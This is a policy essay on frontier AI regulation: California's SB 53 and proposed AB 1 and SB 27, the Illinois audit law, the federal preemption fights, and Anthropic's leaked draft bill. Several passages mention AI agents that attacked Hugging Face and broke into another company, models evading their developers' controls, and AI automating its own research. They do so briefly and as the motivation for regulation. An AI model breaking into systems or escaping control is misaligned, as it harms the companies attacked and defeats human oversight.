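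Legislators questioned AI companies about the results of SB 53 at a hearing on 27 October, where Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of new bills. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, also mentions a letter Anthropic sent Newsom that month, in which the company argued that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. Two years earlier, Amodei had worried that SB 1047 would let the Attorney General seek a court order before any harm had happened.

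### AB 1 and SB 27

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December, the first day of the new session. The table compares it with the two earlier laws, based on her office's description in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and Mowshowitz's reading of the bill in *RTFB* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | AB 1 (California, proposed) |
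|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |
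| Outside examination | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in the company |
| Emergency orders | No | No | Yes |

The state would assign the evaluators, so a company couldn't choose a lenient one. The emergency orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it in-house. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

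Parts of AB 1 would reverse the cuts that legislators made to SB 53 in September 2025. Developers would have to report incidents like those of summer 2026, even though nobody was hurt, and whistleblowers would get more protection.

SB 27, by state senator Josh Becker, addresses the speed of AI development, mainly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, reducing risk and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the use of a new model to automate research. That delay resembles the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposed in November. Other legislators went further, and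 the package described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

None of these bills has passed. California laws usually take effect the January after the legislature passes them, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent, so AB 1 would normally start in January 2028. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would have to sign it, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Since SB 53, the only stronger duty a state has enacted that gives outsiders access to a developer's records is the Illinois audit, which also starts in 2028.

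### Whether SB 53 caused them

Legislators clearly used SB 53's text. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), a bill before the Illinois House in February 2026, had the same official title as SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It also proposed a public computing service called ILCompute, similar to SB 53's planned CalCompute. That bill did not get past committee, but the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as also modelled on the California and New York laws. AB 1 would amend SB 53 and "recast" it under a new name, according to the official summary that Mowshowitz quotes.

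AB 1's supporters also cite SB 53's failures as a reason to pass the new bill. Bauer-Kahan's office points out that it is unclear whether developers had to report any of the past year's incidents, and that the public knows about many of them only because companies volunteered the information. This argument depends on SB 53 having set a reporting threshold, which legislators could then judge too high.

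This shows that SB 53 influenced how the later bills were written, but not that stricter bills would have been less likely without it. After an attack by a large group of AI agents, legislators will write a new law if they have none to amend. California produced a strict bill, SB 1047, with no earlier law to build on.

The events of 2026 are an obvious alternative explanation. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer, told Newsweek that public trust in AI had fallen "perhaps to an all-time low" and pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz thought SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable policy a year earlier, and wrote that he wouldn't have endorsed such a bill then. SB 53 was already law at that point, so its existence can't explain why such a bill has become acceptable since. Experience with SB 53's weaknesses could explain part of the change, but the attack and the faster progress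 of AI research seem much more important.

Illinois is a better test, because its legislature finished work on SB 315 seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the summer's incidents can't explain the audits. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April might explain them. The summaries of HB 4799 and a similar Senate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), mention frameworks and incident reports but no audits. Illinois legislators were evidently copying California before Mythos, and may have decided to go further than California only afterwards.

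There is also evidence that SB 53 held other states back. New York cut the RAISE Act down to something close to California's law. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined SB 53's basic design with a ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also have made developers report stolen model weights even if the theft hurt nobody. The state instead enacted SB 315, which has no such ban and requires developers to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Illinois copied that limit from SB 53, and it was one of the limits that Californian legislators had added in 2025 to satisfy opponents.

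SB 53 probably made later state laws a little easier to draft and pass, and it doesn't seem to have stopped California from considering much stricter ones. Ziosi and colleagues call the act a "critical first step" and credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. This overstates its influence in New York, where both houses had already passed a stricter bill.

In the worked calculation, SB 53's yearly benefit is so small that backing it made sense only if doing so hardly reduced the chance of a strong law. The state record is consistent with that chance having stayed the same or risen slightly. This narrowly favours having backed SB 53, but the evidence covers only fourteen months, and the answer could change if AB 1 fails because legislators think the existing law is enough.

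### Chemicals and spam

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate industrial chemicals, but it let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without new tests. To make a company test one of them, the agency generally needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to get without the test. Arnold and Llerena found a similar circular requirement in SB 53's rule on reporting deception.

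The EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder measures. After that the EPA made little use of its power over existing chemicals. Congress did not remove the "least burdensome" requirement until 2016, forty years after the original act. In 2024 the agency banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

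Some of the pressure for the overhaul came from outside the federal government. States such as California, Maine and Washington had passed chemical laws of their own, and in 2006 the European Union adopted rules that made companies supply safety data. Chemical manufacturers began to want a single national law that the public would trust. They accepted a stronger EPA, and in return the 2016 act put new limits on what states could do.

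Congress removed this kind of pressure with its first law on spam. In September 2003 California banned email advertising to people who had not agreed to receive it, and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December, before the California law could take effect. The federal act lets companies send advertising until the recipient asks them to stop, and gives ordinary recipients no right to sue. It also overrides state laws on commercial email, except for their rules against falsehood and deception.

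Congress required the Federal Trade Commission to study a national do-not-email list and to report on the CAN-SPAM Act within two years. The commission advised against the list in 2004 and delivered its report on the act in 2005. More than twenty years later, American companies still don't need permission before they send advertising by email.

California's law might have failed anyway, because many spammers were abroad or hard to identify. But no state was able to try it and show the others whether it worked.

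### Climate policy and the EU AI Act

The evidence from climate policy is more favorable to weak first laws. In *Sequencing to Ratchet up Climate Policy Stringency*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) used Germany and California to explain how governments can tighten rules that would have been impossible to pass at the start. The obstacles to strict policy they identified include high costs, opposition from people who would lose out, weak public institutions and the worry that other countries will do nothing. An early policy is useful if it removes one of these obstacles before the next vote.

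Germany began paying guaranteed prices for renewable electricity in 1991 and expanded the scheme in 2000. This gave companies, workers and farmers an interest in keeping it, and the growing market helped make solar panels cheaper. A 2002 California law required the state's utilities to get 20 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017. By 2018, legislators had tightened the target four times, to 60 per cent by 2030.

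Policy did get stricter in these two places, so they can't show how often that happens. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Subsidies made clean electricity cheaper, but publishing a safety framework doesn't make a model cheaper to control. A disclosure law also pays almost nobody, so fewer companies would lose money if legislators repealed it.

The European Union's AI Act shows that a law can also start out demanding and get weaker. It came into force in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to a delay. The act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which require documentation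 and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment, began to apply in August 2025 and stayed in force.

The part of the AI Act most like SB 53 survived, but the rules that depended on unfinished standards did not start on time. This supports Anthropic's old argument that detailed rules can come too early. AB 1 could face the same problem, because embedded evaluators will need an agreed way to decide whether a model is safe enough.

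### What lets a law get stronger

Supporters of weak laws often ask for a review date, but these cases give little reason to rely on one. Congress reviewed CAN-SPAM and left its main rule unchanged. The EU wrote several reviews into the AI Act, and the Act's first major revision postponed duties. The Illinois agency will suggest updates to SB 315 every year from 2029, and there will be yearly advice on SB 53's definitions, but neither state's legislature has to vote on the recommendations.

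Other features look more important:

| First law | Who could tighten the rules | Could other governments go further? | Organised support for stricter rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | The EPA, if it could meet a heavy burden of proof | Mostly yes | Health and environmental groups, later some manufacturers | Overhauled in 2016 |
| California renewable electricity law (2002) | The legislature, with advice from expert agencies | Yes | Renewable energy companies and environmental groups | Tightened four times by 2018 |
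| CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | Congress, for the main rule | States could not, except on deception | Weak | Main rule unchanged |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The Commission, for some parts | Member states mostly could not | Consumer and civil rights groups | High-risk duties postponed |
| SB 53 (2025) | The legislature | Other states could | Safety groups and the state Attorney General | Stricter bill introduced after 14 months |

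An agency that can update the rules saves the legislature from having to pass a new law each time the technology changes. The EPA's experience shows that this power is of little use if the agency has to prove too much before using it. The final text of SB 53 gave no agency that power. SB 27 would let the Office of Emergency Services adjust the bill's limits over time, which would make the law easier to tighten or loosen. An agency with this power also needs money and staff, and the fees in SB 315 are a sensible way to pay for both.

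There is clearer evidence that a weak law leads to stronger ones when it leaves other governments free to go further. State laws helped bring about the 2016 chemicals act, and Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped from SB 53 less than a year earlier. CAN-SPAM took that freedom away from the states, and its main rule never got stricter. Four older cases can't prove a general rule, but the mechanism is simple. Supporters of a stricter bill need to pass it in only one state to show that companies can comply, while a company that opposes it has to defeat it in every state.

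A stronger law also needs people willing to work for it, and SB 53 has kept more of them than its modest content would suggest. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and both are now sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, is sponsoring the two new bills as well. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta also recently sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face. White describes the office's monitoring of compliance with SB 53 separately, which suggests that the lawsuit relies on other laws. If Bonta had to use those laws because SB 53 gave him no claim, he has a good reason to ask legislators for a stronger one.

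Audits could add another group of supporters, because once Illinois requires them, auditing firms will have a financial interest in other states doing the same. These firms may prefer frequent audits to strict ones, since developers pay them and can hire someone else the next year. AB 1's state-assigned evaluators would be freer to give a developer bad news.

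## Federal law at the price of state law: the dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Illinois could require audits because California's law left other states free to go further. Congress can end that freedom with one clause, so a company deciding whether to back a federal bill has to weigh the state rules it would override against what it would add. A federal disclosure law that overrode state laws would be an improvement in the many states that have no frontier AI law, but it could cancel the Illinois audits due to start in 2028 and void California's AB 1 before it took effect.

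Preemption can also win votes from members of Congress who would not create an AI regulator for its own sake but might accept one if it stopped fifty state legislatures from writing their own rules. People who want strict rules would then be giving up state laws in exchange for a federal regulator, and whether that is a good trade depends a great deal on how long the preemption lasts.

### The price of a three-year bar

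The worked calculation can be extended to show this, again with invented numbers. Suppose existing state laws bring 0.5 units of benefit a year, and a federal law that replaced them would bring 2. A strong state law would raise the total to 5. From the second year on, such a law has a 20 per cent chance of passing each year, unless federal law bars it. The states can try again as soon as a bar expires.

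| Choice | Value over 3 years | Value over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 4.0 | 29.9 |
| Federal law that bars stronger state laws for three years | 6.0 | 31.5 |
| Federal law that bars them permanently | 6.0 | 20.0 |

Over ten years, the three-year bar is worth accepting, though only by a thin margin, and the permanent one clearly isn't. If Congress extended the three-year bar by a single year, the ten-year value would fall to 29.1, less than the states would have achieved without the federal law. The result also depends on when the danger comes. If only the third year counts, the federal law brings 2.0 and its absence 2.1, because a strong state law would have had a 36 per cent chance of being in force by then.

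### The attempt to freeze state laws in 2025

The first serious federal proposal offered nothing in return for blocking state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an opponents' paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that such a ban would even block lawsuits by people an AI system had injured or defrauded. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the ban would have spared laws that apply to everyone, but agreed that it would have replaced the rest with essentially nothing.

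Amodei called the freeze "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). In late June the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the freeze to five years and change some of its terms. The changes won over few opponents. In a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, the Consumer Federation of America complained that the senators had made the provision worse for the public and better for AI companies. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

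Republicans tried again on 20 November through the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that nobody had published the text of the proposed addition when the attempt began. This attempt also failed. In December President Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws, which also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funds. By June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

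These failures fit the history of preemption. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress does not typically override state law without replacing it with a federal rule. A bargain is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. The best time seems to be after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are deeply entrenched. Outside the budget process, most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and LawAI calculated in 2025 that Republicans would have to win over seven Democratic senators. After two failed attempts at a freeze, supporters of preemption had to offer something in return.

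### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 freeze, then spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill overriding state AI laws. He found Lori Trahan, who wrote that Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks had persuaded her. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

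The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department. CAISI would have become a regulator with a budget of $100 million a year. It would have licensed independent auditors to regularly judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

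Eight days later, with no such law in place, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. The government had no procedure designed for this and did not give Anthropic a hearing.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) treated the order as a reason to repair the draft instead of rejecting it. He had already argued in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build competent agencies before they need them. He now added that this job belongs to the federal government, because no state has comparable resources or legal powers. He therefore wanted Congress to start even if the first rules do little.

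He also thought the federal rules could work better than the state rules they resembled. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't explicitly empower an agency to define those standards for AI. Since AI companies will choose and pay the auditors, he expected auditors to compete by being lenient. CAISI could have countered this by writing rules on conflicts of interest and revoking lax auditors' licences. The draft would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock cited xAI as an example of why this was needed, because it complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety measures only in cursory terms.

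This is a good answer to people who thought the draft merely repeated state law, but it depends on officials using their powers. Bullock conceded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. He thought the powers would still be worth having if events later changed the administration's mind.

Bullock nevertheless judged the draft, as written, to be worse than no law. It failed to protect whistleblowers who reported a serious danger that broke no law. It also left unclear whether a company had to act after an auditor found its safety measures inadequate. Trahan's office was open to correcting both faults. Bullock's main objection was to the preemption clause, whose key phrase, "specifically regulating", had not appeared in any earlier federal preemption law.

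Some commentators thought the phrase covered only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubted that judges would agree. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. Judges could similarly treat a state chatbot rule as regulating development if a company could obey it only by training its model differently, even if the rule never mentioned training. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly cancel laws including a Texas ban on developing AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, and might also cancel some chatbot laws that protect children.

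He worried even more about losing future state laws. States would have been unable to respond to changes in AI in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Congress might also take much longer to improve its 2026 law, since it passes AI laws far less readily than states do.

Others rejected the draft more firmly. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and Roll Call reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

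Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* disputed Bullock's reading of the clause. It said that the administration's unpredictable blocking of models had created more room than ever for a deal in Congress, but that the two sides disagreed about what deal the draft offered. That was a good reason to rewrite the clause, since senators can't weigh what the bill would give up if nobody knows which state laws it would cancel.

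Another argument is that giving up state laws is no concession. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment holds that threats to national security, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under the national government. Bullock accepted about half of this. He thought only the federal government could do the hardest work, but that doesn't show why states should stop regulating before that work has begun.

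### What changed in July

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act was closer to what Bullock wanted. They had added the power to suspend dangerous models and focused the preemption clause on state rules about subjects that the federal bill itself covers. Bullock had said that exchanging state rules for federal ones in this way, such as state audits for federal audits, would be "a very reasonable compromise". The federal rules would still be a ceiling on what states could require, so the coalition ruled out the exchange in its September letter.

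The bill has not become law. It was still before Congress in mid-October, and by late November federal AI legislation had largely stalled. Bills that this Congress doesn't pass lapse on 3 January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

### From Anthropic's framework to its draft bill

In his June 2026 essay, published the same month as the discussion draft, Amodei asked the government to stop models that "do not meet high standards of safety" (quoted by Axios). In its Advanced AI Framework, the legislative proposal based on the essay, Anthropic favoured national standards for disclosure and incident reporting but left the states an important role in AI safety.

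Some congressional offices asked Anthropic what its proposals would look like as a bill, and the company gave a few of them a confidential draft. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

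Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The figures come from SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must plan for and disclose, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government may act. SB 53 also covers risks that are material but not imminent, and it includes chemical and nuclear weapons, which were missing from Politico's description of the draft.

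Independent evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, since the draft provides for no licences or standards. Companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

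The Commerce Department could not then block the model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft also barred any other agency or official from suspending a model.

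The preemption clause in Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not child safety and civil rights laws. In these respects it resembles the FRONTIER Act. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The emergency orders in California's AB 1 might therefore remain valid under the FRONTIER Act but not under Anthropic's draft.

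Finally, only Congress could update the rules. Neither the Commerce Department nor any other agency would have the power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, though in June Amodei had wanted the government to stop models that fell short of high safety standards. A year earlier, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

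The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim credited it with good provisions on companies' own security and with ways to handle models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. These additions matter, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required; must meet federal standards and licensing rules | Required; register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves |
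| Blocking a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend it | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| State orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Not specifically barred | Barred |
| Updating the rules | Federal officials write minimum requirements | Only Congress can change the standards |
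| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker | Stronger |

### The criticism and Cimino's reply

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the reaction put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive. Bullock objected, as he had to the Illinois audits, that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Hashim found it indefensible that Anthropic's bill included no power to update the regime, given that the company's co-founder Jack Clark had recently suggested that AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

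Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noticed that judges would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He thought the draft would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than now. The clause on state courts makes this plausible. A state attorney general can already ask a judge to stop a dangerous activity under general laws, though the judge may refuse. Under the draft, that request would fail if it rested on catastrophic risk.

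Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticism within days in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted at length. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had maintained since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He conceded that the draft's wording on preemption was not precise enough and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't restrain regulation somewhere, so a company that wanted a law had to deal with preemption.

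This last point is fair and explains why the draft contained a preemption clause, but not why states would get so little in exchange. Mowshowitz objected that the draft was not the very strong federal standard that Cimino himself had required.

Cimino defended the court order more firmly. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and a court should guard against its abuse, but that the burden of proof should not be so heavy that nobody ever uses it. He compared the court order to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that even under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down at once and the company to be able to challenge the decision quickly in court, because a loss of control over AI might be impossible to reverse.

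Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for real emergencies. If a dangerous model stays in use for an extra week while a judge studies the evidence, the harm may be permanent, whereas wrongly suspending a model for a week mostly costs money. But Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, because four months earlier the government had forced one of the company's models off the market without a hearing. A rule that let officials act first but required a judge to review the order within days would address both dangers.

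The draft might not have prevented another order like the one against Fable 5. Stanciuc said it would bar other officials from suspending models, but Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. The Fable 5 order formally restricted only foreigners' access. If that didn't count as suspending a model, the draft would have constrained a cautious regulator while leaving in place the power the government had improvised against Fable 5.

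Cimino pointed out that Anthropic had taken the thresholds from California law, though they serve a different purpose there. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz thought the Hugging Face attack had made the argument for lower thresholds easier to win. In that attack, OpenAI's agents broke into another company but killed no one and came nowhere near causing $1 billion in damage, so the attack by itself would not have given the government grounds to block the models.

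### The five principles of November

Cimino had also explained that Amodei's autumn essay on slowing down AI development was too new for Anthropic to have turned its ideas into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in late November and set out an "early outline" of a federal law with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
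- Some evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.
- Government and industry would control the pace of the most advanced development.

Amodei still opposed a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he now thought developers had to slow development enough to steer it safely. Anthropic had already voluntarily given some outside evaluators access, and Amodei presented this and other steps as proof that the company believed in the principles.

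The outline goes further than the October draft, especially on evaluators inside companies and the speed of AI research. It would also put more of a burden on Anthropic, since a delay at the frontier hurts the leading company most. But the outline lists principles without specifying a burden of proof, and the October dispute was largely about such details. The June framework had also seemed strict until Anthropic drafted it as legislation. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

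### Amodei's answer to Bullock

In December Bullock said that Anthropic must be judged by its actions, and Amodei replied in person. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports his explanation that congressional offices had asked for language reflecting the company's approach, and that his team had gone beyond the intended task by turning concepts into a complete document. Amodei said he had not read the document himself. He also said that its preemption language was too broad, but that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. He cited his work on SB 1047, his conversations with governors and his support for tighter laws in several states, and promised to take part in lobbying himself, in the states and in Washington.

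Amodei plausibly had not read a draft that his policy staff sent to a few offices, but this is a weak defence for Anthropic as a company. Legislators could not have known that the text went further than he intended, and in October a spokesperson had confirmed that it represented the company's proposals. If Politico had not published the draft, congressional staff might still be using it as a guide to what Anthropic wanted.

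In EconoTimes' summary, Amodei concedes that the preemption language was a mistake, but he makes no such concession about the other criticisms, which concern the self-certified evaluators, the instructions to judges and the lack of a power to update standards. Narrower preemption would leave more state law in place without strengthening the bill's federal provisions.

### Strong demands in public and weaker text in private

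A company may have good reasons to ask for less in a draft bill than in an essay describing its goals, because a bill needs votes. Anthropic had defended its support for SB 53 in much the same way, and the argument was sound in that case because no stronger bill was competing with SB 53.

By October 2026, a Republican and a Democrat had already introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provided for licensed evaluators and a power to suspend models. In September, senators from both parties had been discussing a power to block unsafe models. The need to win Republican votes therefore doesn't easily explain why a company that wanted strong rules offered weaker ones. Anthropic could reply that the FRONTIER Act had not reached the House floor and that a milder bill might. The parts of Cimino's statement that Mowshowitz quoted relied mainly on other arguments.

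Fear of the Trump administration explains the draft better. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried that the government would be unable to enforce rules on everyone. That fear would explain each of the draft's main weaknesses, because a hostile Secretary of Commerce could use licensing to choose Anthropic's evaluators, rulemaking to single the company out, and a suspension power to punish it. After the Fable 5 order, a company could reasonably want protection from all three.

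But a law written to restrain one administration would also restrain the next, and it would protect a careless developer as much as Anthropic. Congress has milder ways to prevent abuse, such as quick review by a judge or an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss. If fear of the administration was the reason, Anthropic could have said so publicly. Legislators could then have considered that fear on its merits, separately from the safety bill.

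Anthropic acted differently in the states. It split from Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal, which The Information said could set a new standard for AI regulation. In October, the month of the leak, it wrote to Governor Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. Its federal draft would have overridden state evaluation rules like those in Massachusetts and stopped state courts from blocking a model because of such risks. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants federal judges to have that power instead. But state legislators may still wonder whether Anthropic would defend a state law it had supported when Congress considered overriding it.

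Anthropic did more damage by drafting the bill in private than by compromising. Calvin found the lopsided instruction to judges within days of the leak. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft only after criticism like this, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have corrected the same faults without it.

The episode shows that legislators can't infer from a company's essays what it will accept in a bill. It is not good evidence that Anthropic's public demands are insincere, since a company that only wanted to look responsible would be unlikely to propose speed limits on its own research. By Bullock's standard, the useful evidence will be the revised draft, if Anthropic publishes it, and what the company does if Congress tries to override a state law as strict as AB 1.

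### What a Democratic Congress changes

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a repeat of the 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws much less likely. Republicans could try it in 2025 because a majority can pass a budget bill without a filibuster. From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor and can refuse to schedule one that cancels state laws and offers little in return. They can also hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without a new law.

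Democrats can't easily pass a strong law by themselves. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican votes, just as Republicans needed Democratic ones in 2025. President Trump can veto whatever passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump and many Republicans want to limit state AI laws, so they will probably still demand preemption in exchange for a federal law. Democrats will be in a better position to bargain over its terms. They could insist, for instance, on a short bar on state laws, a regulator that can tighten the rules, and keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

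Bargaining power over a federal law also depends on the states. In the veto model, whoever is more comfortable with the status quo can hold out for more. If California enacts AB 1 in 2027, people who want strict rules will need a federal law less, and companies will have more reason to accept a strong one in exchange for a single national standard. Companies therefore have reason to seek a federal deal before California acts, while supporters of AB 1 have reason to wait. Waiting is risky, though, because AB 1 may fail or take effect too late.

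The change of control also weakens an excuse Anthropic could have given in October for a mild draft, that it was writing for a Republican Congress. The House Democrats who will now schedule the votes thought even the June draft, with its licensed auditors, was too weak for the moment, so a revised bill with self-certified evaluators would have trouble getting a hearing from them.
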